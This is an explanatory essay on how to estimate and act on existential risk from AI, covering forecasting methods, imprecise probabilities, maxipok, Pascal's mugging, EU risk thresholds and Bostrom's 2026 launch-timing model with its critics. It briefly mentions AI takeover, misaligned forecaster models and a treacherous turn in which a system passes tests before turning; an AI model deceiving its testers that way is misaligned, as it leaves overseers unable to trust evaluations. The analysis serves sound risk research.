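If past accuracy can't identify the best forecasters, the quality of their methods might. *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2013) concluded that no existing estimate of the risk of human extinction came from a rigorous method. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood...* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims and rated ten methods on their rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups,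 and usefulness for policy. The table shows six of the ten methods.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Fault tree | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian network | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
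| Adapting a large scientific model | High | High | Very low | High |

A Bayesian network is like a fault tree, but it can represent steps that depend on one another. In a structured discussion, experts give estimates and revise them after seeing each other's reasons.

Every source on AI that Beard and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on opinion. They classified Bostrom's 2002 figure of 25% as an individual judgement.

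More elaborate methods don't guarantee agreement. Two research teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Seth Baum, who had worked on the fault tree for AI catastrophe, replied to Beard and colleagues later in 2020. His *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out that to estimate the probability of existential catastrophe, you have to multiply the probability of an event by the chance that it would be severe enough, which depends largely on how well survivors cope. Most of the studies that Beard and colleagues reviewed had left out this second factor, so they didn't estimate the probability of existential catastrophe. The same omission is easy to make with AI, since a 20% chance of AI takeover is a 20% chance of existential catastrophe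 only if every takeover would be one.

Baum also noticed from the ratings that methods producing good results are hard to use. He concluded that there is no easy way to get a good estimate, and that an estimate is worth the effort only if it could change a decision.

In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted that good methods usually take more work, but argued that researchers could easily do better on both quality and effort. Their original paper includes some easy improvements. Forecasters can give their reasons, say how uncertain they are, and spend a few hours on training that makes most people better at judging their own uncertainty. Beard and colleagues think researchers neglect these steps to protect their reputations, because an expert who admits uncertainty seems less credible, and one who explains her reasoning gives others a chance to find mistakes in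 it.

Even a careful estimate of the probability of disaster depends on what people do to prevent it. If we were sure of deflecting every dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but that would be a bad reason to cancel the deflection programme. To handle this problem, Beard and colleagues assume that people will keep reducing each risk about as much as they do now. This assumption is hard to define for AI, because companies work to make their systems controllable partly so that they can sell them.

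### Are words any better?

Narayanan and Kapoor want to "cut the charade of quantification". They call the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war "admirably blunt", although they strongly disagree with it. But a warning in words has no better basis in frequencies or theory than a number does, and it has problems of its own.

People understand verbal expressions of probability differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to write the report, meant a probability of about 65%, but an official who read it had assumed a much lower one. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the phrase, what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He later proposed a fixed range of percentages for each phrase. Years afterwards,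 23 NATO officers still gave widely varying percentages for such phrases.

Bostrom's "plausible" default outcome in *Superintelligence* presents the same difficulty. One reader may take "plausible" to mean 10% and another 60%, and both may believe they agree with each other and with him.

Numbers can be confusing too. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Experts were bewildered, and Narayanan and Kapoor commented that 15% was about a thousand times too high for that label. They take this as a sign that numbers are a bad way to communicate risk. The example seems a better argument against the label than against the number, since without the 15% nobody would have known how worried she was.

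Vague words are also impossible to score. In January 2022, when the Metaculus forecast was 45%, President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility". He would have been right whatever Russia did. Probabilities can be graded with a Brier score, where zero is perfect. Since Russia did invade, Metaculus's 45% scores (1 − 0.45)², or about 0.30, and its later 70% scores 0.09. If Russia hadn't invaded, the later forecast would have scored much worse than the earlier one. A single score means little, but hundreds of them show how good a forecaster is.

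Numerical forecasts can be scored against outcomes, but this advantage mostly disappears for forecasts of extinction, which nobody will ever score. Numerical estimates are still easier than verbal ones to compare with each other and to check for contradictions.

### Ranges and imprecise probabilities

A forecaster who distrusts both exact numbers and vague words can give a range. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, call this a semi-quantified estimate. One of their examples is an estimate, with 90% confidence, that the annual chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. The forecaster can also use words with fixed meanings, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.

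The panel also reports separately how confident its authors are in a finding, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. This would help with AI, because a government learns more from "about 5%, with low confidence" than from "5%" alone, especially if it is comparing the risk from AI with the risk from asteroids.

People often misread ranges. Rowe and Beard complain that journalists and policymakers reduce a range to a single number, either the middle or one of the ends. For accidental nuclear war, the ordinary midpoint is about 3.5% a year, while the geometric midpoint (the square root of the two ends multiplied together) is about 0.08%. The first is more than forty times the second, and the range gives no reason to prefer either. Other readers decide that a wide range means so little is known that they can ignore the risk. Rowe and Beard draw the opposite conclusion, because a risk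 that might be as high as 7% a year deserves more attention than one that is certainly tiny.

Some ranges describe uncertainty about a single number. If you think every value between 1% and 49% is equally likely to be right, your probability is 25%, and you may as well say so. Someone with an imprecise probability, by contrast, doesn't think her evidence supports any particular number, and she declines to treat any value in the range as more likely than another.

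Beard and colleagues describe one way to arrive at such a probability. Evidence that humans adapt well to environmental change might support a 30% probability that humanity survives the next thousand years and a 10% probability that it doesn't. The remaining 60% is left unassigned because the evidence doesn't favour either outcome. On that evidence alone, the probability of extinction is between 10% and 70%. Researchers then combine this with other evidence, which may narrow the range.

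For AI, an imprecise probability fits the evidence better than a figure like 5% or 10%. It also avoids Ed's mistake, since a person who knows very little can give a range that goes down almost to zero. But she can't calculate a single expected value from a range. Suppose a project is worth its risk only if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%, and her range is 1% to 50%. The project is worth it at the bottom of the range but not at the top, so she needs a further rule to decide what to do.

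## Does the right decision depend on the exact probability?

Someone who only has a range of probabilities can't calculate a single expected value, but she may not need one. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a vaccine has a 30% chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise does nothing, its expected value is 0.3 × 1,000, or 300 lives. A health service using expected value would fund it ahead of a treatment that is certain to save 200. It would make the same choice at any probability above 20%, so a range of 25% to 90% would be enough to decide. A more precise estimate is needed when the probability is close to the point where the decision changes.

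### The size of the future

Bostrom has argued that this point is extremely low for existential risk. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", quoted in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, he wrote that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for one kind of utilitarian. This utilitarian adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, gives future people as much weight as present ones, and judges gambles by expected value alone.

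Bostrom's 2003 paper is mostly about delay in settling space. Until people do, stars waste energy that could support enormous numbers of lives. But the stars will last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

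In 2013 he made the same argument with his lower figure of 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point then saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ lives in expectation, which is 100 million. For people trying to do good impartially, he proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

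Suppose a foundation can either save 100,000 lives for certain or pay for research that would remove a thousandth of the risk of human extinction, however large that risk is. The table shows the expected number of lives the research would save.

| Risk of extinction | Counting 10¹⁶ future lives | Counting 8 billion people alive now |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 trillion | 800,000 |
| 1% | 100 billion | 80,000 |
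| 1 in a million | 10 million | 8 |

If future lives count, the research is the better choice in every row, even though the risk in the last row is 100,000 times smaller than in the first. If only living people count, the research is better only in the first row, so the foundation has to find out whether the risk is above or below 1.25%.

On Bostrom's 2013 assumptions, the probability hardly matters when someone compares reducing existential risk with ordinary good causes. It matters a great deal when she compares two actions that both affect existential risk, because the number of future lives multiplies the value of both equally and so can't determine which is better. Suppose a long pause in AI development would lower the risk from AI by two percentage points, but would also leave humanity without AI's help against engineered pandemics. The pause is worthwhile if losing that help adds one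 percentage point of risk, but a mistake if it adds three.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, object that maxipok assumes nearly all possible futures are either close to the best or close to worthless. In their counterexample, a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. Someone who followed maxipok would support this government, even though it would lower the expected value of the future from 99% to 95% of its full value.

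A follower of maxipok could reply that permanent authoritarian rule is itself an existential catastrophe, but a 5% loss is hardly drastic. The counterexample also depends on the risk of extinction being 1%. If the risk were 10%, the world government would be the better choice, so even someone who cares about the whole future of civilisation would need to know roughly how large the risk is.

### Pascal's mugging

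The main objection to Bostrom's argument is that, if a large enough payoff can make up for any tiny probability, tiny probabilities of vast payoffs will dominate every choice. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue two years later. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until he is promising 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Even if Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will deliver is only one in a quadrillion, his expected gain is 1,000 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

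Bostrom's larger estimate of 10⁵⁸ future lives raises the same problem. On that estimate, an action that lowered existential risk by one part in 10⁵⁰ would save 100 million lives in expectation. But nobody could tell whether an action, such as posting a letter, had an effect that small, or whether it raised or lowered the risk.

One remedy is to cap the value of any outcome. At some point, larger offers from the mugger then stop being more attractive, but saving more lives also stops being better. The economist Robin Hanson suggested giving a lower probability to any claim that one person can affect vast numbers of others. Yudkowsky pointed out that someone who applied this strictly would refuse to believe she could affect that many people even after overwhelming evidence.

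Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of reasoning strongly influences people who work on AI safety. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God, however unlikely he is to exist, because the penalty for being wrong is an eternity in hell.

### Counting only people alive today

If the risk from AI is several per cent, one can argue for reducing it without mentioning future generations. Gowers made such an argument in October 2026, when he explained why he had agreed to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, he wrote, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

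The 0.1% must mean 0.1 percentage points, because a thousandth of the world's population is about eight million people. A 0.1% relative reduction in a 10% risk would save only about 800,000.

On Gowers's assumption, the mathematicians' work has a one in a thousand chance of preventing extinction. That is far higher than one in a quadrillion, and people wear seat belts on journeys with a much lower chance of a crash. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the stakes are high even without counting future generations. They write that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would justify spending orders of magnitude more on prevention and considering "draconian measures such as stopping AI development". They therefore want good evidence for the 1% before anyone acts on it.

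Gowers supposes a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, but nobody has shown that mathematicians could reduce the risk by that much. The calculation depends on the size of the reduction, which a P(doom) doesn't include. If research could halve a 1% risk, it would save 40 million lives in expectation, whereas research on a 20% risk that nothing can reduce would be pointless.

### Deciding without an agreed number

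People who can't agree on a probability can still agree on a decision if all their estimates fall on the same side of the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which an action stops being worth taking. Suppose that launching a powerful AI would save 400 million lives through better medicine if it went well and would kill all 8 billion people if it didn't. The two sides balance when

(1 − p) × 400 million = p × 8 billion

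which gives a break-even risk p of about 4.8%. Somebody who puts the risk between 10% and 30% and somebody who puts it between 20% and 90% would both oppose the launch, and they have no need to settle their disagreement.

This doesn't work for a person whose range is 1% to 10%, because the break-even risk lies inside that range. Many people's honest ranges for AI are at least that wide. The break-even risk also depends on what people value, so two people who agree exactly on the risk could still disagree about the launch. If they count the loss of 10¹⁶ future lives, the break-even risk falls from 4.8% to about one in 25 million. In Bostrom's simplest 2026 model, which counts only people alive now, it is about 97%.

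Another approach is to choose measures that help at any plausible level of risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Planners for climate change and natural disasters use a formal version called robust decision making, testing each option against many plausible futures and several measures of success. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the method's suitability for advanced AI is still largely untested. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is a poor fit too, because it handles high uncertainty and hard-to-quantify harms badly.

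For example, suppose that better computer security would save a million lives by preventing ordinary cyberattacks and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. Suppose also that halting AI development would remove nine tenths of the risk but cause 100 million deaths by delaying medical progress. The table shows the expected net number of lives saved, counting only people alive now.

| Measure | If the risk is 0.01% | If the risk is 10% |
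|---|---|---|
| Better security | 1.08 million | 81 million |
| Halting development | −99 million | 620 million |

Security helps whether the risk is low or high, so a government can adopt it without knowing the risk. But measures worth taking when there is hardly any danger may be far too weak when there is a lot. If the risk is 10% and the government adopts only security, it gives up more than 500 million lives in expectation. To choose between security alone and stronger measures, the government needs to know whether the risk is above or below about 1.6%.

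A more cautious government could choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If it can't say whether the risk of a project is 1% or 50%, it acts as though the risk were 50%. This rule seems to favour not building superintelligence, since the worst result of building it is that everyone dies.

However, the worst result of not building superintelligence might also be that everyone dies. An engineered pandemic or a nuclear war could cause human extinction, and a superintelligence might have prevented it, as Bostrom argued in 2002. If the worst outcome is the same either way, a government that looks only at worst outcomes has no reason to prefer either option. It could ask which worst outcome is more likely, or ignore those too improbable to take seriously, but it would then be estimating probabilities, which this approach was supposed to avoid.

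### What the EU accepts as an estimate

In the European Union, companies with the most advanced general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code requires companies that follow it to estimate the probability and severity of each "systemic risk" from a model. The estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and the code doesn't rank these formats. A company can give a score such as "moderate" or "critical", combine "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", or give ranges for the probability in percent and the damage in euros.

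Companies that sign the code also have to write scenarios for each risk and estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next level of danger. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and combined forecasts. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the requirements to model and estimate risk a major advance, because companies often neglect to work out how a model could lead to harm.

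The combination of "unlikely" and "high" comes from a risk matrix, a grid with probability along one side and severity along the other. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) strongly recommends such grids for comparing risks and deciding which to deal with first. But "unlikely" is as ambiguous as "serious possibility" was in the 1951 report on Yugoslavia. One company might use it for a 20% chance and another for one in 10,000. The Commission could fix this by giving each word a range of percentages, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.

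The code also sets no maximum probability of harm. Each company defines its own criteria for what is acceptable, adds a safety margin, and explains to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. It can't release the model if it concludes that the risk is unacceptable. It normally has to define levels of danger by what a model can do, and may also include risk estimates. Companies in other dangerous industries have less freedom. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* looked at nuclear power, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, and found that government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable.

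### Numerical limits on risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples of such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per year for each plant and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

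The AI specialists' median forecast in the 2022 tournament was a 3% chance of human extinction by 2100. That averages about 1 in 2,600 per year, which would be unacceptable for a power station under the nuclear limits. The superforecasters' 0.38% averages about 1 in 20,000 per year, which falls between the two limits. The groups differ by a factor of eight, but neither estimate is low enough to count as broadly acceptable. Even the superforecasters' is about fifty times too high. Supporters of AI could argue that its benefits justify more risk than a power station's do. But society might want a stricter limit for a technology that could kill everyone at once than for one that endangers the people who live nearby.

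An OECD article on the AI Action Summit, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warns against relying on this comparison, because precise limits like those in aviation and nuclear power are hard to set for AI. Superintelligence has no failure records to base such limits on.

AI companies mostly set capability thresholds, which trigger extra precautions once a model can do certain dangerous things. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to say when severe risks would become intolerable, but they could define this point by capabilities instead of probability. OpenAI, for example, counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI 10% on how far it expresses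 its risk tolerance in numbers. Other thresholds refer to "meaningful uplift" for people trying to make biological weapons, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes as the right concern but too imprecise to enforce consistently.

Koessler and colleagues propose setting a limit on the risk first and working out the capability threshold from it. Suppose a regulator decides that a new model may raise the yearly chance that terrorists obtain a biological weapon by at most 0.01 percentage points. If 20 groups try each year and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the existing risk is about 0.02%. The model may then raise each group's chance by half, and testers can look for such an effect by comparing how well novices do a laboratory task with and without the model. But if 200 groups try each year, the model may raise each group's chance by only a twentieth, so a tenfold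 error in the estimated number of groups changes the capability threshold tenfold.

A limit on the *increase* in risk has another weakness. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if companies judge each model against existing ones, the total risk can keep climbing without anyone noticing. Ten releases that each add 0.01 points all stay within the limit, but together they add 0.1 points.

One argument for numerical limits is that a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model will be tempted to decide that its risk is acceptable, and a limit set in advance makes this harder. Limits also make it easier to spend safety budgets consistently and to act on the results of a risk assessment. As long as a company stays within the limit, it can replace its safety measures with better ones.

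The main argument against numerical limits on risk is that the estimates are so unreliable. Limits may make the estimates worse, because a company that will lose a product if it reports a 2% risk has a reason to report 0.5%. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) notes that companies may do this unintentionally, and recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify. Setting a limit also requires somebody to decide how much danger the benefits of AI are worth. Koessler and colleagues think governments have the most legitimate claim to make that decision, and for now advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds and to let numerical limits inform their decisions without determining them.

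TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft US bill, proposed by Anthropic, under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. These thresholds set how severe the harm must be but don't specify how likely it must be.

Another proposal is to have the probability itself trigger regulation. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) suggests that an outside body or government agency should build AI forecasters that can read every leading lab's code, training runs and research notes. Each forecaster would estimate the chance of specific events, such as a biological disaster if a company releases its new model, over periods of one to twelve months.

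The company would no longer make the estimate itself, and the forecasters could build a track record on less serious events, though not on extinction or loss of control. They would also run on the same kind of advanced models they were assessing, so if those models were misaligned, the regulator couldn't trust the forecasts either.

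## How does Bostrom's 2026 model turn a risk into a launch date?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026), Bostrom asks when to release a superintelligent system, given that research makes it safer over time but people keep dying while they wait. A limit on risk, by contrast, determines whether a company may release a system.

Bostrom rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, because a person who puts down the gun is safe. He thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and without much better medicine everyone alive today will die too. Bostrom writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", reversing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

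This comparison requires a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On that view, extinction is bad because it kills eight billion people, and the loss of later generations doesn't make it worse. Bostrom also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, digital minds with moral status, and the possibility that we live in a simulation, although he thinks they matter.

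The results show what timing would be best if only the lives of present people counted. In a note on the version he posted online, Bostrom says that finding the best timing overall would require considering other important factors. He told readers there that he would not argue that this person-affecting view is correct.

### Now or never

In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. Without it, they have 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). A failed launch kills everyone at once. A successful launch permanently gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, so people live for about 1,400 years on average.

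If x is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

At a risk of 97%, everyone has a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years. That averages out to 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would have had anyway.

The general formula is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

Here m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch, and m1 is the rate after a successful launch. The weights q0 and q1 measure how good a year of life is before and after it. The simplest model has m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and equal weights. If life after the launch were twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

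The x in these formulas is the chance that everyone dies, not the chance that the AI is misaligned. Bostrom suggests that even a 100% chance of misalignment might be tolerable, since a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. Whether it is tolerable depends on what happens to the survivors. If a misaligned AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone and otherwise gave people the new medicine, they could expect 700 more years. If the risk were the same but survivors got nothing from the AI, people could expect only 20 more years, half of what they have now.

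### How long to wait

People can also launch later, when the system is safer. Suppose research cuts the risk by 10% of its current value every year, so that a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. In the appendix to his paper, Bostrom writes the risk after t years as p0 × e^(−rt), where p0 is the starting risk and r is the rate of decline. A yearly fall of 10% makes r equal to −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The expected number of years people have left is then

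E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt))/m1

The first part is the number of years people can expect to live before the launch. The second part is their chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years they then gain.

Whether to wait another year depends on how high the risk still is. In the model, 2.5% of people die each year. At a risk of 50%, half of those people would have gained a long life from an immediate launch, so a year's delay costs about 1.25 percentage points of success. It also lowers the risk by 5 points, so waiting is clearly better. At a risk of 10%, the delay costs 2.25 points and gains only 1. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches

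(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r) = (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.105) ≈ 19%

The risk that everyone dies takes about 9.4 years to fall from 50% to just under 20%, the level at launch. That wait matches the figure in Bostrom's table of results. Waiting raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, although about a fifth of the people alive at the start die before the launch.

The table shows the best wait for other starting risks and rates of safety progress.

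| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years instead of 31.4 in the top right corner. A reader who reprogrammed the model found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.)

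The best wait is short when safety improves very fast, because the needed improvement comes soon. It can also be short when safety improves very slowly, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If safety doesn't improve at all, r is zero and the threshold returns to 97%.

The model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of 2.5% a year would mean 200 million deaths annually, but the actual figure is 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the population. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan but puts far too many deaths in the early years, since most people die in old age. With a death rate of 0.8%, the launch threshold in the example falls from 19% to about 6%, and the wait rises from 9.4 years to about 20. The right answer within the model is probably in between, because the people alive today will die at a faster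 rate as they get older.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications. People may care less about years further in the future, life after a successful launch may be better as well as longer, and people may be reluctant to gamble with their lives. The table adds these one at a time to the example with a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year. The waits come from his tables, and the break-even risks follow from his assumptions.

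| Assumptions | Best wait | Break-even risk if safety never improves |
|---|---|---|
| Only length of life matters | 9.4 years | 97% |
| A year of life counts 3% less for each year of delay | 11.3 years | 44% |
| Also, life after the launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 72% |
| Also, people are averse to risk | 8.4 years | 61% |

The break-even risk of 97% assumes that a year of life a thousand years from now is worth as much as next year. A discount rate of 3% cuts that risk by more than half, because a life of 1,400 years is then worth only 33 undiscounted years, while the 40 years people can already expect are worth 18.

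Bostrom represents caution by assuming that each extra year is worth less to someone who already expects many. Doubling a lifespan then adds only about 67% to its value, so someone with these preferences would refuse a coin toss between living twice as long and dying immediately, as most people probably would.

The better life would be after the launch, the stronger the case for hurrying, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, waiting would still be better at risks above about 34%, assuming safety improved by 10% a year and the same 3% discount rate. This is because a year's delay hardly reduces anyone's chance of getting that life.

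The best wait stays between about 7 and 11 years in this example, but it varies more when safety improves slowly. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, adding the 3% discount rate changes the best wait for a 50% risk from zero to 29 years.

### Why the pause comes late

So far, safety has improved at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to improve fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help with their work. Later, they will have solved the easier problems. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls like this once AGI arrives:

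| Period | Length | Yearly fall in risk | A 50% risk ends the period at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Very slow progress | No end | 2% | – |

The best pause is 3.6 months if AGI arrives with a 5% risk, 1.3 years if the risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. Each pause ends exactly when one of the model's periods ends, so the results depend largely on the lengths of those periods, which Bostrom chose by judgement. Nobody has measured how quickly safety improves once AGI exists. If fast progress lasted four years instead of one, the best pause could be much longer.

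In another version, people can also speed up the work that leads to AGI. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years and the risk, now 50%, would fall by 5% a year until then. The best plan is to build AGI immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. This raises the chance that everyone dies at launch from 20% to 26%, but people get the benefits five years sooner. But if the risk starts at 80%, the best launch date is about two years after AGI would normally have arrived.

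Bostrom sums up the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI, then being ready to slow down before deploying it fully. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are right, AGI is close enough that moving faster would save little time, and the advice about slowing down before full deployment matters more.

Bostrom doesn't think the models justify a policy on their own, because nobody can simply choose a date. A pause that comes too early may leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help more. A ban could push development into military projects or less careful countries, or could become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to work on safety, but he thinks such leads last only a few months.

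### What testing adds

The models above assume that people know how dangerous the system is. The last model doesn't, and starts with the seven equally likely risk levels, from 1% to 99%, that average 50%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20% risk fails a test 20% of the time, and one with a 95% risk fails 95% of the time.

Even one such test, run at the very start, would lower the average risk from 50% to about 20% if the system passed and raise it to about 80% if it failed. Researchers should therefore plan to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance.

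Testing doesn't always make the launch safer. In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people who get good test results no longer wait as a precaution. In another, it lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and cuts the risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. By his measure, testing leaves people better off on average in both scenarios, but only if they let the results change their decision.

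The model leaves out the possibility of a treacherous turn, so a series of passed tests should be much less reassuring than it is in the model.

### The missing future generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the restriction to living people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom argue for speed and then tell critics he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which view they work out first, especially if a catastrophe might come before they get to the others. Bostrom had planned to analyse the impersonal view, which also counts people who may exist in the future, but he left it out for length and says he may never get to it.

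Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, complained there that the paper often leaves out the condition that its claims hold only for someone who ignores future generations. Its conclusion, for example, calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" without this condition. Bostrom had already told another reader that ethics may be so complicated that people need to study it one part at a time, and that the person-affecting view could have some weight in a "moral parliament" without deciding everything. He replied to Habryka that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live, and that it can be useful to work out what follows from a moral view that philosophers take seriously. This is a good defence of the analysis, but it doesn't answer Habryka's complaint about the wording.

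Habryka also argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on very small chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The simplest model does justify such gambles, since under it any generation with 40 years left to live should accept a 97% risk of extinction for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years.

Even a little concern for future generations makes the wait much longer. The reader who reprogrammed the model assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. They can still expect to live about 1,000 more years, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. Bostrom's own argument from the size of the future implies that someone who gave future people the same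 weight as people alive today would wait far longer.

### The promised medicine and the alternatives

The models' results also depend on how much longer people would live if superintelligence went well. Bostrom calls a life expectancy of 1,400 years conservative, because better technology could also prevent accidents and infectious diseases. But if success added only 20 years to people's lives, the best wait in the original example would rise from 9.4 years to about 20.

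Bostrom also assumes in his models that everyone alive gets the medicine. If only a tenth of people got it, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the break-even risk would still be 77%. But the other nine tenths would share the danger and gain nothing, so their break-even risk would be zero. Another reader pointed out that a few powerful people might use an obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, an outcome worse than death. The models leave out such outcomes, and including them would lower the acceptable risk.

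Several readers asked why people should depend on superintelligence to live longer. Ordinary medical research might slow ageing, and cryonics, the freezing of people who have just died, might preserve them until someone can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a reason to wait longer. He thought there was a reasonable chance that cryonics already works, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for it and that longevity research has been slow so far.

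His paper includes a version in which the death rate drops to 0.07% as soon as AGI exists, before anyone launches it. In the scenario with a 50% risk, the best pause then rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a lower discount rate. But he never estimates how likely such a drop is, so the main results don't account for it. He thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall, since AI just short of AGI could, for example, help people make biological weapons. A rise would favor a shorter pause.

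### Who may accept the risk

A launch would put everyone at risk, including people who object, whereas a heart patient decides about her own operation. Häggström notes that the paper doesn't mention consent, and he thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects most people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but the models can't show that he is wrong, because they are about how long and how well people live, not what they want.

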